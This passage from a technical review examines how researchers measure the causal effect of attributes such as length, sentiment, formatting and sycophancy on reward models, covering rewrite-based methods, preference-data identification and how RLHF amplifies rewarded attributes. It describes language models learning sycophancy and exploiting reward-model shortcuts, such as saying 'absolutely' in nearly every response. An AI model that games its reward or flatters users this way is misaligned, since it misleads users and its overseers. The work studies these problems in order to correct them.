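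Reber and colleagues present their assumptions as sufficient for imperfect rewrites to identify an effect. This shows that identification is possible in principle, but not that it succeeds for a particular attribute.

### Tests with a known answer

The first test measured whether film reviews that start with a vowel get a higher reward, which presumably they don't. Reber and colleagues added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel and left the others alone. In one review with typos in 30% of its words, the original scored −7.6, and the rewrite and the double rewrite both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite gives an opening vowel an effect of −2.0, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives zero. Across the collection, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of typos rose, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

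Comparing the rewrite with the double rewrite also cancelled other off-target changes. To make one review start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend". The double rewrite begins "My ex-girlfriend", so both texts imply a breakup.

For the second test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and estimated the effect of a review's length, which should be close to zero. They built 11 collections of about 9,000 reviews each. Across the collections, the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to 0% among negative ones. The naive estimate changed greatly with the mix. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but became slightly more negative, and the RATE estimate hardly changed.

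The last of these collections contains no short positive reviews and no long negative ones. The positivity assumption therefore fails completely, and no method that only adjusts for differences among existing texts could separate the effect of length from that of sentiment. Rewriting supplies the missing texts, which is its greatest advantage over the methods in the earlier sections.

A third test varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in 5,148 responses. RATE's estimate of helpfulness's effect stayed nearly constant while the naive estimate changed, but the true effect is unknown.

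Reber and colleagues say that if rewriting errors did not cancel, the estimate would change with such correlations. This is true of errors like the typo corrections, but the rewriter that adds a useful example to every positive response would add the same 2 points in every collection. The vowel test could have revealed such an error, because its answer is known, but changing the opening word is unlikely to change much else. Making a response more helpful or more complex could easily change other attributes, and nobody knows the right answer for helpfulness or complexity.

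### Length in working reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to leading reward models of the time. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. They conclude that "length bias", the widely reported tendency of reward models to favour long responses, may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

They also use RATE to reassess a model from the company NCSOFT, whose developers had tried to correct several biases of an earlier model, FsfairX, including its preference for length. By this measure, the improvement on length is smaller than it first appears, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

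Eight randomly chosen answers from the forum collection ELI5, which the paper prints with their scores from a third model, ArmoRM, show how the estimates can come apart. These are the average rewards:

| Original answers | Original | Rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short ones | 0.109 | 0.138 (longer) | 0.134 (shorter again) |
| Four long ones | 0.123 | 0.114 (shorter) | 0.114 (longer again) |

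In this small sample, the naive estimate of the effect of length is 0.014, the single-rewrite estimate is 0.019, and the RATE estimate is 0.002. Lengthening the short answers seemed to add 0.029, but 0.025 of that remained after GPT-4o shortened them again, probably because it had also tidied them up. For instance, one original begins in lower case and repeats a word, and its rewrites do neither.

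But the shortened answers may not be as short as the originals. One original lists "Smaller form factors available" among the advantages of solid-state drives. The double rewrite, which is meant to be short, adds that they are smaller than hard drives and ideal for compact devices. If the rewriter leaves such additions in, the two texts that RATE compares differ less in length than ordinary long and short answers do, and that alone will make the effect look smaller. The added information also drops out of the comparison because it is in both versions. There is good evidence, then, that naive comparisons exaggerate the effect of length, but it's hard to say by how much without dividing each effect by the difference in word count.

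### The instruction defines the attribute

In a study based on rewriting, the instruction largely replaces the codebook in defining the attribute. Reber and colleagues give the example of two instructions, "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information or clarification". The second is clearer, but it turns helpfulness into something close to informativeness. They recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instruction until it produces the intended change.

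When a response was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they told it not to. Some responses had no sentiment to reverse. After two rewrites, a neutral question about whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size became one about folding them "so that they're annoyingly the same size". They avoided datasets where such neutral responses were common.

The example of a longer response in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) shows how much else can change when an instruction asks only for a change in length. The short version says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging, cycling and a daily minimum of 30 minutes, refers to cortisol levels instead of stress, and says only that people "may experience" the benefits. It is also more specific, more technical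 and more cautious. Whether those changes are off-target depends on whether "length" means only the number of words or also includes what people usually add when they write more.

A rewrite instruction doesn't determine which responses to average over. Reber and colleagues found that the effect of helpfulness on treated responses can differ substantially from its effect on untreated ones. They suggest that reward models may share the asymmetry of human preferences, in which losses weigh more than gains. That explanation seems unlikely, because a reward model scores one text at a time, and its input doesn't include which version came first. Either differences between the two groups of responses, as with the campaign advertisements, or drift between the rewrite and the double rewrite would be enough to explain the gap.

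*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a reward model's measured reliance on an attribute depends on the texts used in the audit as well as the model.

### Counterfactuals written by people

Before language models could rewrite well, researchers paid people to do it. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what each said about one aspect: food, service, ambiance or noise. A worker might have to turn praise for the food into criticism, or remove any opinion of it, and leave the rest unchanged. This produced a collection of 15,089 texts. Five other workers labelled each aspect of every text, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars.

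These labels provide a check that RATE lacks. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the edit's goal. To estimate effects, Abraham and colleagues used only pairs of texts from the same original whose labels differed for one aspect and agreed for the other three. But the labels don't cover length or style, and many edits were extensive, with sizes clustering around 0.28 and 0.77 on a scale where 0 means an unchanged text.

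The collection also shows how the same changes affect people. This table gives the effect, in stars, of going from criticism to praise, for human raters and for a classifier that Abraham and colleagues had trained to predict the stars:

| Aspect | Human raters | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

They describe the two sets of effects as well aligned, and the order is the same, but the classifier gives service and ambiance about a third to a half more weight than people do. Only the comparison with the human column shows which of the classifier's effects are too large.

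Here too, the effect of praising the food depends on whether the comparison review criticises the food or doesn't mention it. Removing criticism of the food raised the human rating by 1.37 stars, and removing praise lowered it by 1.02.

Abraham and colleagues used these effects to test methods for explaining a classifier's behaviour. Most did no better than simple matching, which replaces the edited review with an unedited one that a model had labelled the same way on all four aspects. This result is encouraging for anyone who can list the attributes that matter, but restaurant reviews are a favourable case because a few aspects explain most of the rating.

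### Newer models and other controls

The reward models and the rewriter in the RATE study date from 2024 or earlier. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the double rewrite to four reward models trained on a slightly later collection of preferences, again with GPT-4o as the rewriter and with 100 queries for each attribute. On average, the reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people asked to choose between the versions preferred the longer one 33.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the models favor length more than people do. It is consistent with RATE's small effects, because a model can score the longer version higher fairly often but only by very little.

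They also report that the models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. But the instruction they print for undoing the structure is identical to their instruction for undoing sycophancy. It tells the rewriter to remove agreeable language and doesn't mention structure. This is probably a misprint, but if they used it, both versions would have been structured.

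More recent models seem to differ even in the direction of length's effect. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, on school mathematics problems. They had a language model expand correct solutions from 171 words to 477 on average, and checked how often each reward model still preferred the correct solution to a wrong one of 184 words. An older model, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct solution more often when it was verbose, while several of the newer ones chose it less often. Fein and colleagues think efforts to remove the preference for length went too far.

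This was a single rewrite, so any clumsiness or mistakes introduced with the extra words would lower the measured effect of verbosity. Those flaws can't fully explain the penalty, because the DeBERTa model gave the longer versions of the same texts higher scores. Making a text verbose is also a different treatment from making it longer, and a reward model could penalize padding in a finished solution while still rewarding a longer answer that adds content.

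*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses another control for off-target change. It measures the effect of verbosity and emoji on a reward model's internal representation by subtracting the representation of a matched control rewrite from that of the rewrite that changes the attribute. Both texts have been through the rewriter once, which avoids the drift that can affect RATE. But the control can't remove off-target changes that occur only when the rewriter adds the attribute.

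Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show why some control is necessary. A language model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Counting changed answers therefore gives little evidence about the effect of gender. RATE is less exposed to this problem because it averages differences that can be positive or negative, so random changes in score caused by wording mostly cancel out and only widen the confidence interval.

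*VoirDire* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, mathematically bounds how much imperfect rewrites can distort the results. The bound grows as rewriting errors get larger relative to the change the researcher intended to measure. An error that hardly matters for an attribute with a strong effect could therefore hide a weak effect. This could be a problem for RATE's estimates for length, which are small. Checking the rewrites directly would help. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has two language models grade each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it makes the intended change and preserves the rest, although one of these models also writes the rewrites.

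For some attributes, a researcher can rewrite responses without a language model. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, changing nothing else, and the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, wrote rules that delete one feature, such as formatting or a closing summary, and keep the remaining text word for word. They used these rules to explain excess reward, meaning reward that language models gained in training but that two larger reward models did not confirm. With a reward model based on Qwen, formatting accounted for 35% of the excess for one language model and 8% for another. With a reward model based on Llama, it accounted for at most 4%. Such rules make it easy to check that nothing else in the text changed, but they work only for features that a program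 can find and delete, so they could not be used to make an answer more helpful.

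## What an effect on reward does and does not show

Whether a given reward model rewards length depends on what else changes with length. Suppose a model adds half a point for each fact in an answer and subtracts a hundredth of a point for each word of filler, and that each fact takes ten words.

| Answer | Facts | Filler words | Total words | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical short answer | 5 | 50 | 100 | 2.0 |
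| Typical long answer | 10 | 100 | 200 | 4.0 |
| Short answer, padded | 5 | 150 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Short answer, facts added | 15 | 50 | 200 | 7.0 |

Typical long answers score 2 points more than typical short ones, which is the natural effect. If a researcher holds the facts fixed, only filler can make an answer longer, and the effect of length is −1. If the researcher holds the filler fixed instead, the effect is +5. Two studies could therefore correctly report opposite effects of length on reward. An editor told only to make an answer longer will add some mixture of facts and filler, so a study that uses such edits could get almost any figure between −1 and +5.

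This probably explains part of the dispute about length bias, which Reber and colleagues suspect is mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The naive estimate includes the value of the information long answers usually contain, while the double-rewrite estimate excludes the value of any information both versions share. Neither estimate is enough to show a bias, because a bias is a departure from some standard. A reward model should score an answer higher for having more useful facts, so showing bias requires evidence of what careful readers prefer, such as the human choices that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected.

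Researchers often trace the concern to *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), whose subtitle says it investigates "length correlations". Later papers cite it for different claims. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) cites it for a correlation between length and reward. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) cites it for the claim that reward models mistakenly rely on length. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites it when describing length as a feature with no value for a careful reader. A natural effect is enough to support the first claim, but the second needs an isolated effect and the third needs evidence about readers.

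### What preference data can identify

Attributes can also be entangled in the data that a reward model learns from. Raters usually see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that

Pr(rater prefers y to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The reward function r is fitted to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If the reward of y minus the reward of the other response is 0, the predicted chance that a rater prefers y is 50%, and if it is 2.5, the chance is 92%. Only this difference matters, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions.

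Now suppose that every answer in the collection uses 20 words per fact. Reward A gives half a point per fact, and reward B gives 0.025 points per word.

| Answer | Facts | Words | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 5 | 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| In the collection | 10 | 200 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| New, padded | 5 | 200 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Both functions predict that raters will choose the second answer over the first 92% of the time, and they make the same prediction as each other for every other pair the collection could contain. They differ on the padded answer: reward A scores it the same as the first answer, while reward B predicts that 92% of raters will prefer it to the first. A third function, which gives one point per fact and subtracts 0.025 per word, fits just as well and gives the padded answer a score of 0.

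More pairs of the same kind can't show which function is right, even if every rater cares only about facts, because raters who care only about length would make the same choices in these pairs. The collection needs pairs in which the two kinds of rater would choose differently.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar turn this requirement into an assumption they call *latent positivity*, under which every combination of the features that affect the reward must be able to occur. They also assume consistency, unconfoundedness and a feature list that captures everything relevant to the reward. Under these assumptions, the average preference between two new responses equals the average preference between responses in the data that have the same features.

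Near-violations of positivity also cause problems. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and simulated raters who gave truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following a weight of ¾. They varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data, then tested the reward models on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs in which the scores were negatively correlated.

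| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy falls by only 1.7 points on similar data but by 6.7 on pairs that break the correlation, so an ordinary test on similar data would hardly reveal the problem. The gap between the columns is already 4.8 points with no correlation in training, so something other than that correlation must cause part of it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the decline as a statistical problem rather than a failure of identification, because every combination could still occur and enough data would in principle separate the two scores. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is realistic.

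*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) introduces an artificial correlation by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. If the additions were independent, 64% of pairs have the phrase only in the preferred response and 4% only in the rejected one. Training on 16 pairs that favour the phrase for each pair against it strongly pushes a reward model to reward the phrase, although no rater did. The paper's training method, which tries to separate causal from non-causal features, reduced the reward's sensitivity to spurious attributes.

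Raters can also cause confounding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. If people rate only answers to their own questions, the data won't show how other users would rate the experts' answers. In a test with simulated labels, some raters cared about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, all three reward models predicted a group's judgments on the other kind correctly less than 55% of the time. Mixing the prompts improved all three. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend collecting data in which researchers deliberately vary the features, instead of relying on better model designs alone.

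A developer who only wants better texts doesn't need to know which attribute raises the reward. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, define the value of a language model as the average response if random readers saw random texts from it. They estimate this value by weighting the responses from an experiment that assigned texts to readers at random. The weights are the same kind as in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, with the model's texts as the new collection. The method doesn't need a codebook because its only aim is a high average response.

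Random assignment matters here for the same reason as in any study of whole texts. In one test with the Hong Kong arguments, Lin and colleagues reversed the sign of every rating before training a model to predict ratings. A language model that learned only from those predictions got significantly worse, while one that also used the original randomised ratings did not. GPT-4 judged the results. It agreed with human judges about as often as they agreed with each other, but agreement between humans was only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even a perfect version of this method would show only which texts do well. A developer who wants to know whether length caused the ratings would still have to separate it from the texts' other attributes.

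### Surface and content

Several methods from 2026 are designed to find attributes that a reward model should ignore. They all depend on a distinction between the surface of a response and its content, and some of the papers justify that distinction more fully than others.

*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. An explanation names a behaviour, such as answering the question before giving context. An editing model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it.

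In the best result, 48.4% of explanations passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of those that GPT-4o wrote for the same reward model. Edits that moved the reward up or down at random would pass both tests a quarter of the time, so passing is only modest evidence for any one explanation. Testing both directions gives some protection against an editor that tidies up every text, because its edits will tend to raise the reward both times and the second edit will then fail.

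The editor is instructed to preserve unrelated content, reasoning, errors, length and style as closely as possible. One printed example shows how hard this is. In reply to "Why can cattle fly?", the lower-scoring response says confusingly that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly" but can't fly naturally. The editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rose by 2.7 points. In the higher-scoring response, the editor moved the same statement from the beginning to the end, and the reward fell by 1.3 points. The second edit mostly changes the order of the answer, but the first also adds a clear and correct answer that was missing, so the 2.7-point rise doesn't measure the effect of directness alone.

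The researchers then used the explanations to find six suspected biases in one reward model, including padding, polished language and "scope broadening". They had another language model decide which behaviours had little to do with quality, and some of its choices are debatable. In their example of scope broadening, the response adds that precision and recall also matter to a model's performance, which some users would find useful.

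To remove the biases, they rewrote rejected responses to include these behaviours and trained the reward models to keep preferring the original winners. They also trained a comparison version on the same amount of ordinary preference data. These are the accuracies on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks:

| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
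| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2 | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of each gain. But on a second test, JudgeBiasBench, most of the gain for FsfairX and RM-Mistral came from the targeted data. Better scores on these tests are useful, but they don't show that the six behaviours no longer affect the models' rewards, because the tests don't measure each behaviour's effect separately.

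*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) intervenes while the reward model is learning. For each pair, it uses rules to change the formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases of the preferred response, and keeps the prompt and the rejected response fixed. If the gap in reward between the two responses changes a lot, the pair gets less weight in training. For example, if the only edit removes the headings and the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the pair's weight drops from 1 to 0.7. The weight drops further if an edit reverses which response the reward model prefers, but never below 0.1.

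On the hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where style is a poor guide to quality, the method raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a small reward model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for a larger one. The small model still did no better than chance. Measuring sensitivity only once, before training, lowered its accuracy to 38.5%. Liu and colleagues explain that the model hasn't yet learned which shortcuts to use at that point, so the measurements pick out the wrong pairs.

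Liu and colleagues say that the edits preserve meaning, but they check only that an edited response stays close to the original and that edits to mathematics and code keep elements such as numbers. They concede that some edits may remove useful information. The reward gap should then change, but the method treats that change as a sign of a shortcut and gives less weight to a pair from which the model was learning something correct.

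Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* uses a language model to find surface patterns in a collection of texts. The model reads examples without their labels and writes each pattern it proposes as a small program that returns true or false, so each program is a codebook function. The method keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. For text classifiers, it then edits each pattern out of the text while preserving the correct label, and measures whether the classifier's prediction changes.

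They applied only the first stages to RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected responses, and did not test any reward model. In the safety questions, the odds ratio between apologetic refusal and being the preferred response was 161. In a set of questions that have several equally correct answers as well as wrong ones, the odds ratio for length was 2.0. In the questions that test precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate patterns remained after these stages.

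These figures describe associations in the benchmark, without holding the rest of each response fixed. Ravuru and Srivastava present the patterns as known reward-model biases, but refusal is a doubtful example, because refusing a dangerous request may be what makes a response better. In their own experiments with film reviews, sentiment words had average odds ratios of about 5 with the correct label, but none of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect on the classifier when the editor removed it. They explain that sentiment words express what the label measures. In another task, a pattern with an odds ratio of 10 affected neither of the two classifiers they tested. A pattern in RewardBench 2 could likewise have a large odds ratio and no effect on a particular reward model.

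### What training changes

Reber and colleagues write that it isn't clear how the sensitivity they measure translates into the behaviour of a language model trained on the reward. An isolated effect is the change in reward when only one attribute of a text changes, but training makes high-scoring responses more common, along with all the attributes they contain.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the consequences for an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on a reward model. Training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Let p be the share of responses to a prompt that have some attribute. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average of e^(βr) among responses with and without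 it, and let M be the average over all responses. Then

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / M.

When training is weak, this is approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the attribute − average reward without it).

The last bracket is a natural effect, calculated from the language model's own responses to one prompt. The factor p(1 − p) is zero for an attribute the model never uses, so that attribute can't become more common this way, however large its isolated effect.

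Training on a reward can make an attribute more common even when the attribute's isolated effect on that reward is zero. In an invented example, a reward model gives one point for a correct answer and ignores headings. A language model uses headings in 40% of its answers to a question, and 80% of those answers are correct, compared with 50% of the answers without headings. With β = 1, m₁ is 2.37 and m₀ is 1.86, so training raises the share of answers with headings from 40% to 46%.

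Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that would stop an attribute from becoming more common. They apply it to sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the same formula, log(m₁/m₀)/β, works for headings and gives a penalty of 0.24 points. With that penalty, headings stay at 40%, but they now lower the reward. In this example, a developer can't have both a reward that headings don't affect and a language model that uses headings as often as before.

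Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction of the change for sycophancy. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's false belief and 64 that corrected it, and compared the average rewards. Agreement had the higher average reward for about 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, the kept response agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had the higher average, and less often on the others. This supports the prediction, although choosing among finished responses is simpler than training.

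Training can teach a model to use an attribute that raises reward on its own, when the attribute is easy to add. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) added half a standard deviation of reward to any response that contained the word "absolutely". Over 100 steps of training, the models came to use the word in nearly every response. Most attributes are harder to add without changing anything else.

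Wang and colleagues compare how well the two kinds of effect forecast the results of training. They continued training each of six copies of a small language model separately with eight altered reward models and one unaltered one, for a total of 54 runs. The alterations raised or lowered the reward for headings and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. The researchers made their forecasts from the models' responses before the runs began.

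One forecast uses each feature's isolated effect, called its *price*, which is the average fall in score when a rule deletes the feature and keeps every other character. The forecast combines the changes in these effects with information about which features occur together in the model's responses. The other forecast uses the covariance between a feature and the change in reward among responses to the same prompt, and doesn't require a list of priced features. For a yes-or-no feature, this covariance is the natural effect on the change in reward multiplied by p(1 − p).

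| What the forecasts explain | Covariance | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the 20 changes with a consistent forecast | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Size of changes in headings, lists and length | 82% | 50% |
| Size of changes in length alone | 84% | 7% |
| Size of changes after switching to three better reward models | 77% | 30% |

The first three rows leave out two of the eight alterations because training on them made responses so long that many reached the length limit. The percentages also depend on scaling factors that the researchers fitted to the results. In a stricter test, they reused the first experiment's factors for the three better reward models, and the covariance still explained 66%.

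The isolated effects did well for headings and lists, where each method beat the other once. They failed for length, which had no estimate because no rule can delete length from a response. The 7% therefore shows what can happen when a list of isolated effects leaves out a feature that matters, not that an isolated effect of length would be a poor forecast. A fairer test would measure the effect of length by rewriting responses, train on the reward, and see whether the answers got longer.

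These results support using the naive estimate to predict what training will do, even though it is misleading about what a reward model responds to. For the prediction to be good, the responses must come from the language model about to be trained, and they must be compared with other responses to the same prompt. An average over someone else's dataset of responses meets neither condition.

The forecast also goes out of date as the model changes. Wang and colleagues used the covariance to rank the alterations by how much they would widen the gap between the reward and the scores of stronger judges. After 20 to 30 steps, the ranking had a correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, it had reversed (−0.77), although the forecasts for headings, lists and length still held. The ranking of the three better reward models didn't reverse. These results all come from one language model with 1.7 billion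 parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

### What a claim should state

Anyone who claims that a reward model rewards an attribute should define the attribute precisely enough for someone else to code it. They should also state what stays fixed, because the effect of length with the facts held constant can have the opposite sign from the effect with the filler held constant.

Anyone who reports an effect on reward should name the prompts and responses they averaged over. If their claim is about what training will do, those responses should come from the language model that will be trained, and the relevant comparison is usually the natural one. If it is about what the reward model itself responds to, they should say who or what rewrote the responses, with which instructions, and what other changes they found when they checked the rewrites.

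Wang and colleagues deleted formatting from 18,537 responses by language models trained on their original reward model. Deleting the list markers lowered the reward by 0.03 standard deviations on average, deleting the headings and bold type lowered it by 0.17, and deleting both lowered it by 0.49. So list markers raise the reward by 0.03 in responses that keep their headings and bold type, and by 0.31 in the same responses without them. The first figure alone would suggest that this reward model hardly rewards lists, which is a poor summary of the second. Deleting the list markers keeps every word the same, but it may also make the items harder to tell apart, and the reward model may be responding to that.
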